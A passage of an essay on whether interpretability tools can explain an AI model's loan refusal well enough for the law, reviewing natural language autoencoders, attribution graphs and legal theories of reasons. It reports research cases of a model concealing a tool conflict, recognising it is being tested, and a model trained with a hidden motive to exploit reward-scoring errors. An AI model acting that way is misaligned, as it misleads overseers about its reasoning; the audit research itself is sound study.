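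Two language models produce the labels. One, the explainer, proposes descriptions of each group. The other, the simulator, receives a description and the texts, but not the real profile, and predicts the profile's values. The software keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

Arora and colleagues tested the automatic labelling on eight groups that people had picked from the Dallas circuit. The automatic descriptions of what the groups respond to had an average correlation of 0.774, against 0.779 for a human expert's. For descriptions of what the groups do to the output, the figures were 0.812 and 0.648. The comparison slightly favours the software, because it kept the best of 20 attempts. But the whole pipeline also recovered a sensible circuit for the Dallas question without anyone reading the neurons. When the researchers switched off a cluster labelled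 "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%.

Their other example is closer to a loan decision. A user in a hurry complains to Llama that it gives "the most ridiculous advice", has five pills left over from breakfast, and can't remember which to take next. In about 28% of runs, the model gave harmful advice, such as taking all five. The software found a group of 23 neurons triggered by the word "ridiculous". Doubling their activity raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%, and switching them off lowered it to 12%. The experiment confirmed that a word nobody would have expected to matter had pushed the model towards dangerous advice. A refused loan applicant would want to know whether something similar had influenced the decision.

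But finding those groups took more than 150 variants of the prompt. An applicant has only one file, though a bank could probably generate variants automatically. The researchers still choose the number of clusters by hand, and the tracing still takes attention as given. The labels can also be misleading. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful advice completely, but Arora and colleagues think the group's actual function here was following instructions in general. If they are right, a bank that copied that label into a letter would be giving a false reason.

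### Putting activations into words

ADAG still produces a diagram. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, produce English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes this quantity small:

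$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is its description, $\text{AR}(z)$ is the activation the reconstructor rebuilds from $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

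This formula doesn't require the description to be in readable English, or even to relate to the activation's meaning. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

Fidelity here is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions recover. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports 0.712 from an outside rerun of Anthropic's public versions.

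The audit findings are the best evidence that the descriptions are useful. In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491, along with a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. Similarly, the bank's model could cite the credit report but base its recommendation on something else. The Court of Justice's words "actually applied" concern that difference.

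In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model produced any, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, adds that the descriptions showed signs of the model recognising that it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

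The test with a known answer used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited errors in the system that scored its answers during training, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. That is a large improvement, and nobody had built the NLA with this motive in mind. But even with the NLA, the auditor missed the motive about six times in seven, which is far from reliably detecting most problems.

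### What a good reconstruction proves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed roughly flat throughout training even as fidelity rose. The descriptions are more reliable on broad themes than on details. Given a text on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check them by other methods. That is sensible in an audit, but an applicant contests details. A description that correctly identifies employment history as the theme does not help an applicant whose employment dates the model misread.

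The descriptions also depend on which layer the NLA reads. In the hidden-motive test, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often included the model's particular biases but never the motive that linked them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) go further with a philosophical objection. They argue that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description is enough to identify it. Suppose the verbalizer described the loan file as "text about a gap in employment, which the model counts against the applicant". The first half might be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If the second half said instead that the model does not count the gap against the applicant, the score would change only to the extent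 that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector, regardless of which version was true. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will treat such a sentence as testimony.

Some evidence supports this view. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from a similar tool, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the tool did, so its descriptions were more useful for identifying an activation than for explaining what it contained.

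Legal reasons are about causes, and the most direct test of whether interpretability tools help identify causes is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from ordinary prompts and measured which edits to the prompt changed them. They then showed an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved the agent's predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three developers. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

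Activation oracles have an apparent advantage for legal use, since a bank could ask one why the model recommended refusal, but the answer could be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason about memorable brand names. The question gives the oracle material for a plausible story, and "why did it refuse this applicant?" would do the same.

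Karvonen and colleagues limited the tools in their test to reading activations, which excluded the interventions that make attribution graphs convincing. They also tested mostly simple behaviours. In a summary of the work, they still defend using these tools in audits, arguing that no other method gives evidence about a model's internal states. But they conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output are only suggestive.

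An optimist can reply that NLAs are a few months old. In a November follow-up, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to fix several of the faults. They had an NLA read 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once instead of one, gave it information from earlier in the text, and added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and so did most of their other measures. However, when they rewarded truth throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged.

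Two measures did not improve: how well the descriptions revealed a blogger's age, and whether they showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. To test for the hint, Bazzani and Mossing showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, and then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last one wrong, it might have followed the mark, or it might have made the same mistake anyway. They tested whether a reader could tell these cases apart from the NLA's description. Neither the changes to the method nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They tested only one small model, but if they are right, an applicant won't be able to learn from better descriptions whether the gap made the difference, and somebody would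 have to run the experiment to find out.

Experiments of that sort are already cheap. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigator runs 5 to 15 edits per behaviour, for about one to two dollars in total. In one case, it found that the model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code because the variable names were misleading. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses before the investigator renamed the variables and in 1 of 30 afterwards. This is progress on explaining individual outputs, but the method doesn't use interpretability.

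### DeepMind's negative result

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting prompts in which the user wants help doing harm. The test included innocent prompts that looked harmful and kinds of jailbreaks (wordings that get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training examples.

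The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. On the unfamiliar prompts it scored about 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A classifier that used one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders, including on tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising.

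The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) described a broader shift from reverse-engineering whole models to work that the team can test on concrete safety tasks.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have a fair reply, much of it from Smith and colleagues themselves. They used the features to discover that only their harmless examples contained questions, and cleaning up such flaws probably helped the probe. They report that a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on a similar task about the misuse of biology, and they say it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Subhash Kantamneni, the first author of the other critical study, kept working on interpretability and went on to help lead the work on NLAs.

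For the applicant, though, the change of direction may matter more than the scores. A probe detects something people already know to look for and can label examples of. The bank could train one to detect employment gaps, and it would show that the model had represented the applicant's gap, but not that the gap affected the decision. A field that concentrates on such tasks could become very good at detecting dangerous models, and Amodei's forecast could come true, without anyone having explained why a model refused a loan.

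### The legal list again

The new tools help more with intelligibility than with the other five things the law requires of an explanation. An NLA produces natural-language text, and ADAG can label a circuit without a specialist. But the NLA's text is not yet suitable as a letter to an applicant, because it consists of four or five fragments about one token, often with remarks on punctuation and on what word might come next.

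The tools also make explanations faster to produce, at least for short inputs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A loan file could easily be twice that long. Averaging activations over a longer passage reduces the work but can blur the result. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on averages over a whole turn of a conversation. An AI judge preferred its features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 95% for features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. That loss could matter because an explanation has to be about the particular person affected by the decision.

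Researchers can test ADAG's claims by switching neurons off, but they need some other method to confirm an NLA's description. Faster tools would not help if a large model's decision has no short, accurate summary. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what counted against them, and reading activations has so far added nothing measurable on that point.

None of this work addresses how an outsider could check an explanation. A regulator who received an NLA's account of the refusal would have text that one language model wrote about another. The regulator would need the weights, the file and the means to intervene in the computation to test it, as with an attribution graph in 2025.

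## The view that legal reasons and mechanisms differ in kind

Some critics think a loan applicant would still be missing something even if the tools became as good as Amodei hopes and the bank could get a complete and accurate account of how its model processed the file. Legal scholars argue that reasons in law have purposes that a description of a machine cannot serve, however accurate the description is and however simple the machine. A separate argument, from AI research, is that no description of a model as complicated as the bank's can be both short enough to read and true. This second argument would apply even if no law required explanations.

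### Four functions of reasons

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) set out the legal argument in *The Case Against Explainability* and develop it in a longer law article, *Lost in Translation* (2023). They distinguish an explanation, which gives the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which shows why the decision was right. In their example, a company explains layoffs by saying that it no longer needs the staff, and justifies them by adding that a recession has cut demand. The example does not quite separate the two, because the recession is also a cause of the layoffs.

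The refused loan shows the difference between reasons and mechanisms more clearly. A researcher might find that "feature 4,112 raised the refusal score" and that this feature reliably represents a gap in employment. The finding would correctly identify a cause, but it would not establish why a gap is a good ground for refusing this loan, or who at the bank thinks it is.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues list four functions of reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting the people involved as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They had in mind the explanation tools of 2023, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input mattered. Some of their objections are therefore to poor explanations, and only some would still apply to a perfect account of the mechanism.

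Having to write reasons can improve an official's decisions, because the official works more slowly, notices gaps in the argument, and may find that a favoured decision is impossible to defend. A model is under no such pressure, and an explanation produced afterwards cannot change the output it explains. This is less true of a model that writes out its reasoning before making a recommendation, since that text feeds into the recommendation. A perfect account of how the model reached its output could also help the bank's staff improve decisions. An employee who saw, before the refusal went out, that the model had treated parental leave as unemployment could correct the error. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might affect the people around a model, but they expect the effect to be small.

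Some proponents of this view think the main function of legal reasons is to restrain human judgement, and they cite juries as evidence. They argue that jurors need not give reasons because deliberation and the need for unanimity already restrain them. But *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) reports other justifications for not requiring reasons from jurors: public accountability could push them towards popular but legally wrong verdicts, and challenges to their reasoning would slow down the courts. The jury example therefore doesn't show that restraint is the main function of legal reasons.

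Due process covers the right to a hearing and the right to contest a decision, and a perfect account of the mechanism would help a great deal with both. An applicant who learns that an employment gap counted against them can send proof that there was no gap. *Lost in Translation* quotes the scholar Martin Shapiro's view that "retracing the administrators' decision making process is the essence of all judicial review", and a full account of the mechanism would let a court do this literally.

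Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object that explanation tools only roughly indicate what the model did, and that a lender can choose whichever explanation is hardest to dispute. A perfect account of the mechanism would largely remove both problems, though a lay person would still need someone to translate it. But an applicant might agree that there was a gap and argue that two years spent caring for a dying parent are not a sign of a bad borrower. To make that case, the applicant needs to know why the bank treats gaps as a risk, and even a perfect account of feature 4,112 would not explain that.

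**Respect for agency.** Giving people reasons treats them as able to weigh those reasons and respond. It also affirms the decision-maker's standing as a responsible agent, but this no longer applies when a model decides. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can respect anybody, though they leave the philosophical question open. But one of their examples of respect for autonomy is manufacturers' duty to warn customers about a product's risks. A warning label fulfills that duty if it is true and people can read it, whoever drafted it. By that standard, giving the applicant an accurate account of the refusal would respect them to a fair degree, because it would help them decide what to do next.

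Giving reasons strengthens a decision-maker's authority by making them more accountable and legitimate, and by guiding other people's conduct. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think machine explanations are very good at increasing authority, and this worries them. They cite evidence that GPT-4 could write coherent explanations of wrong answers, and that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with an empty justification. A perfect account of a model's decisions would reduce this danger, because it would expose bad decisions as well as support good ones.

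A mechanistic explanation would do less for accountability and guidance. Giving reasons helps hold officials to account partly because they care about their reputations and want to avoid sanctions. Reasons guide conduct because they are general. Someone who gives a reason for one decision usually states a rule that covers others, and is then under some pressure to follow it. An account of how a model processed one file doesn't commit anyone to a rule for later cases, and the features it describes might not exist after the provider's next update.

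### Who stands behind the refusal

The main things a perfect account of the mechanism lacks are justification and responsibility, and the bank could supply both. Its letter might say that the model counted a fourteen-month gap against the applicant, and that the bank treats long, recent gaps as a risk because borrowers who have them default more often. The account of the mechanism would support the first claim, and a manager at the bank would take responsibility for the second.

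But the bank may have had no view on employment gaps until it read the account. With a traditional scorecard, somebody usually chose the factors in advance and can say why. A frontier model learns its own factors in training, and a bank that merely tells it to assess the file has not decided whether gaps should count. If the bank looks for a rationale only after discovering that they do, that rationale played no part in the decision. It is hard to see how it could belong to the procedure and principles "actually applied", as the Court of Justice requires.

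A bank could avoid this by settling its lending criteria first and writing them into the model's instructions. It could then use the account of the mechanism to check whether the model had followed them. If it had, the bank would have a justification that predated the decision and evidence that the decision rested on it. If the model had relied on something else, the bank would have to decide the application again. The mechanism would then be evidence for a legal reason and wouldn't have to be the reason itself.

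### What the law asks about causes

The law's wording gives the mechanism a larger role than the list of functions suggests. Under both the European test and Regulation B, a sensible justification is not enough if it had no influence on the decision. *Lost in Translation* describes a similar requirement in American administrative law, where an agency must show how it reached its decision as well as justify it. Under "hard look" review, the agency must reveal the factual and legal basis of its decision and show a rational link between the facts and its choice, partly to guard against reasoning after the fact.

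Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, reviewed when American law requires explanations and what these must contain. They found little consistency in when, but a good deal in what. A useful explanation answers at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
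- Why did two similar cases get different results, or two different cases the same result?

All three are about causes. American credit law even accepts a factor stated without justification. But European law probably requires more, because someone contesting a decision may want to dispute its rationale as well as its facts.

However, Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that varying the inputs, as a bank would to produce a counterfactual, is enough to find these causes without opening the model. In their view, an explanation does not require tracing "the flow of bits" through an AI system, just as explaining a person's decision does not require tracing signals through neurons. The legal interest in causes therefore strengthens the case for mechanistic interpretability only where varying the inputs is not enough. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected that raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image,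 would be difficult to turn into terms people use. A file of letters and bank statements raises a similar problem.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that trained networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as an answer to a "why" question that gives somebody understanding, and they connect understanding with compression. A pendulum's equation and starting conditions give all its later positions, so they can replace a long table of observations. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A network that does well on new cases has picked up some of the regularities in its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised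 account of its behaviour, in terms of the internal structures it has learned, the "ur-explanation".

This gives them a strict test of truth. Two accounts can predict the same outputs but describe different routes to them. To be what they call explanatorily faithful, an account must also get the intermediate steps right:

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for every layer } i$$

Here $s_i$ is what the activations at layer $i$ would be if the account were true, and $x_i$ is what they are. An account that attributes the model's refusals to low income could predict every refusal correctly and still fail, because the model was using employment gaps that happened to coincide with low income in every file. The "actually applied" test makes much the same distinction between the factor that was used and one that only predicts the decision.

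But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions also exclude justification. In their view, mechanistic interpretability gives causal accounts, which trace step by step how an output came about. They contrast these with explanations by purpose, such as that the heart is there to pump blood, and explanations by general law. A bank justifies a refusal mostly by purpose and rule, since it wants to be repaid and has a policy about who is likely to repay. Although Ayonrinde and Jaburi are enthusiastic about mechanisms, they are quite close to the lawyers on this point. They also limit the field to explaining models, whereas decisions come from whole systems. The bank's system includes its cut-offs, the software that fetches the credit report, and perhaps an officer who signs the decision.

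They also don't show that people could understand the ur-explanation. A model may use "alien concepts", which matter to its computation but can't be translated into human terms. Interpretability can succeed only if these are few or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they are, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but don't argue for it. If it is false, feature 4,112 might respond to a pattern in the timing and size of card payments that predicts default but has no name. The bank would then know exactly what caused the refusal but be unable to explain it to the applicant.

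### The argument from compression

Even if every concept had a name, there might be too many to list. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, one should be able to build a far simpler model that does the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

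Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that a summary can capture a model's core features. But it loses the long tail of unusual cases, which much of the model's complexity exists to handle.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers a formal version. Rao measures the complexity $K$ of a model or an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its outputs. If $f$ is the model, $g$ is an explanation and $c$ is a fixed constant, then:

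$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

$g$ and $f$ must differ on some input. If they agreed on every input, the program for $g$ would also be a program for $f$, and $f$ would then have a program shorter than its shortest one.

This is true but weaker than it sounds. One disagreement on one conceivable loan file is enough to satisfy the theorem, and it need not be on this applicant's file or on any file that a bank will ever receive. The size of the weights also overstates $K(f)$. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that a good deal of the file is redundant. (The shortest program would surely still be much longer than a paragraph.)

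Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations, and negligible error. That would be a serious problem for a law that required a readable substitute for the whole model, but the GDPR and Regulation B require reasons for a single refusal.

### One refusal at a time

An explanation of one decision need not describe the whole model. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues put it, one person's refusal may be due to payment history and another's to insufficient income. Rao makes the same distinction mathematically, by comparing the explanation with the model only on inputs close to the one in question:

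$$\varepsilon_{\text{local}}(k, x_0) = \inf_{K(g) \le k} \; \sup_{x \in N(x_0)} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the applicant's file, $N(x_0)$ is the set of similar files, and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. For each explanation of complexity at most $k$, the formula finds the largest error on the similar files, then takes the smallest of these errors. This value can't be larger than the equivalent error over all files, because there are fewer similar files to check, and it can be much smaller.

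An explanation can score perfectly on this measure and still be useless. If the model refuses every file that closely resembles the applicant's, "the model refuses" is a short local explanation that reproduces the outputs without error but gives no reason for them. The applicant needs a short account of what caused the refusal, and whether one exists depends on the case.

In a made-up example, a model refuses applicants when the points for refusal outweigh those against. For one applicant, low income adds 3 points for refusal and the rest of the file adds 1 point against, so "Your income was too low" is a short and true explanation. For another, 200 small cues in the bank statements add 0.02 points each, 4 in total, and the rest of the file adds 3.5 points against. Any four of those cues make up only 2% of the case for refusal, and the model would still refuse if any one of them were missing.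 A notice that listed four of them would be badly misleading, and a complete one would have 200 entries.

A concept that covered all the cues would solve the problem. If they were all signs of irregular income, for example, the notice could say "irregular income". But no short notice would be true if the cues had nothing in common that people could recognise.

The Dallas graph shows that a short summary of how a large model reached one answer can sometimes survive testing, although most attribution graphs were less satisfying. Clear refusals are more likely to resemble the low-income case. Borderline refusals, which applicants have the most reason to contest, are more likely to resemble the case with 200 cues. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a complex model can never have a short, true explanation of a decision, but it does not answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual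 cases.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the general worry that faithful explanations become uselessly complex as systems grow. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that the explanations will be short. Unlike biologists, people who must legally explain a model's decisions also have to make each explanation clear to a lay reader within a month.

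Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study what happens inside models by starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify, strengthen and suppress. Suppressing such a pattern could show that it caused a refusal, without anyone tracing a circuit. They therefore object mainly to building explanations up from small parts, and their argument leaves room for the kind of causal finding that the law needs.

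Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that a divide-and-conquer approach to explaining AI does not show how a system works as a whole, which people need to know for safety. In lending, a regulator might read a thousand true explanations of single refusals and still not know what policy the bank was in effect following. Explaining refusals one at a time also makes them harder to justify. A bank can avoid most of the compression argument by explaining only one decision, but to justify that decision it has to state a rule that applies to other people too, and a short rule may not describe what the model does with their files.

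The argument from purposes therefore shows that a bank must supply the justification itself and answer for it, even with a perfect account of the mechanism. It does not show that the bank can omit the causal explanation, which European and American law both require. The compression argument shows that no short rule can replace a frontier model on every file. It proves much less about a single refusal, because whether a short explanation is possible there depends on how often a few causes that people can name account for most of the decision.

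## The view that AI should meet the standard set for human decision-makers

Before banks used models, a loan officer read the file and gave a reason or two for refusing a loan. Nobody asked what had happened in the officer's brain, and the law generally accepted the stated reasons unless someone had evidence that they were false. Some philosophers and lawyers think a model's stated reasons should count in the same way. If they are right, much of the difficulty described so far disappears, because a frontier model can already write a fluent, specific letter about any loan file without anyone looking inside the model.

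### The case for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make the philosophical version of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They support a right to an explanation but object to what people expect it to contain. People justify decisions with practical reasons, usually a few sentences about what the decision-maker believed and wanted. In their example, Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. That explains her choice well, and a list of her brain states would not improve the explanation. Judges and officials explain their decisions in the same way, so Zerilli and colleagues think a system that replaces them should not have to provide a deeper explanation.

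Zerilli and colleagues objected to a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy AI that substantially affects a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Human decision-makers could not meet that standard either. A loan officer relies partly on hunches, and one who likes an applicant for being well dressed is unlikely to record that. Zerilli and colleagues would accept explanations that don't require access to a system's internals, such as how much each factor counted or what change would have altered the result.

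*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the US law firm Debevoise, gives a practical version of this view. The firm has an interest in the conclusion, since it advises companies that use AI, and the post carries a notice that it may count as attorney advertising. The post separates "model explainability", the internal mechanisms behind an output, from "rationale explainability", the main factors behind a decision. American credit law requires only rationale explainability. A law firm's hiring committee couldn't provide model explainability for its own decisions, since its members may not even agree on which factors were decisive. Debevoise concludes that most decisions by generative AI can already be made as explainable as human ones.

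That conclusion depends on a model being able to report the main factors in its decisions, which the post doesn't show. Its CV-screening example assumes that the tool could name the two factors that weighed most, and its mortgage example involves a conventional scoring algorithm and a human underwriter. The post says that a language model asked to explain an output will answer, but that the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". If so, the model lacks both a reliable rationale and a readable mechanism, and the case for holding AI to the human standard depends on people explaining their own decisions about as badly.

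### What people know about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson present the classic evidence that people can be wrong about why they made a choice. In a shop, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

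In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were expected to be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the prompting raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never cited the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

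Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the studies are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The stocking study is also still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptics who rely on it have misidentified what introspection is supposed to detect.

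In a later experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of each person's fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected.

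The later evidence is less dramatic here too. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 64 people and found that their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported anything. Many participants had apparently noticed and kept quiet. Some of the comparisons involve very few people, but if this is right, the participants knew their own choices better than Johansson and colleagues thought. That should not reassure a court much, though, because they went on to justify a choice they knew they hadn't made.

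The best evidence that people can report their reasons comes from a task closer to lending. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two housing studies and 0.57 for films. About half of the people in the housing studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

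Morris and colleagues also paid other people to look at someone's choices and work out the weights behind them. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, so the choosers seem to have had some access to their own reasons and weren't just inferring them from their choices.

A US credit notice asks for the principal factors in a decision, which is close to what Morris and colleagues measured. People seem to report these factors fairly well when someone has set them out, but badly when the influence is something they would never consider a reason, such as an item's position on a table. None of the participants was a loan officer reading a long file, but the human standard still looks higher than the argument for parity assumes, at least for ordinary factors. Other psychologists have found the opposite error in the public. Young (2022) describes work by Bonezzi and colleagues,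 who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

### Why a machine might owe more

Philosophers who defend a double standard agree with Zerilli and colleagues that consequential decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. They argue that more transparency is feasible with software than with a brain, because engineers can inspect its design and change it. They cite the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Investigators needed to know that the design let a single faulty sensor push the plane down, not just that the stabilising software "believed" the nose was too high.

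Engineers can record every activation in a frontier model, but they can't yet turn that record into an explanation. They can, however, inspect everything around the model. For example, if the software that prepared a loan file had cut off the last ten pages, an engineer could find this in the logs. The model's own explanation for refusing the loan would probably not mention the missing pages, because the model never received them.

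In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. He argues that people's hidden processes are much the same from one person to the next and familiar from long experience, while those of AI systems vary with their data and design and change quickly. His main worry is catastrophe, but he applies the point to discrimination as well, since a system may discriminate in new ways and conceal it in new ways. People know that a loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's good suit, but nobody would have guessed that the word "ridiculous" could push a model towards dangerous medical advice, as it did with Llama. Hill does not measure how uniform people are, but institutions do find it easier to guard against familiar faults.

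A person who gives a reason can be questioned about it. A lawyer can ask a loan officer, under oath, why another applicant with the same gap got a loan, and can compare the answer with emails and with what colleagues remember. An officer who lies risks being fired or prosecuted. A language model will also answer follow-up questions, but it generates each answer anew, and a bank that asks a week later can usually give it only the file and the earlier text, not a memory of making the decision.

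Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. That argument was reasonable for the systems of 2018 but is much less convincing for language models, because developers train them with rewards, and a reward can favour an account that sounds good over one that is true. The bank can take responsibility for a model's refusal as it would for an employee's, provided it has settled its own reasons in advance.

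Scale is harder to assess. A loan officer who treats employment gaps oddly affects a few hundred applicants, some of whom can try another branch. A model that treats them the same way does so in every file, and if several banks use the same provider, an applicant may face the same treatment at each of them. Zerilli and colleagues point out that some human decisions, such as a supreme court's, also affect millions of people, so they argue that the standard should depend on the stakes and not on the kind of decision-maker. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice it still implies a stricter standard for a model that handles all of a large bank's loans, because its stakes are higher than any one officer's. They also concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, which matters more now than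 it did in 2018.

But repetition also makes a model easier to investigate. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can be more open to scrutiny than a person, because an investigator can rerun it with one thing changed. A loan officer who sees the same file again with one detail changed will remember the first version, and can't judge the second as if it were new. A bank can run a model on both versions a hundred times each. A well-known form of this test changes only the applicant's name. Kleinberg and colleagues meant this partly as a defence of algorithms, and it works as one, but it also weakens the case for accepting a model's stated reasons. The law accepts an officer's stated reasons partly because it has no better way to check them, whereas it often has a better way to check a model's.

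### How Claude adds 36 and 59

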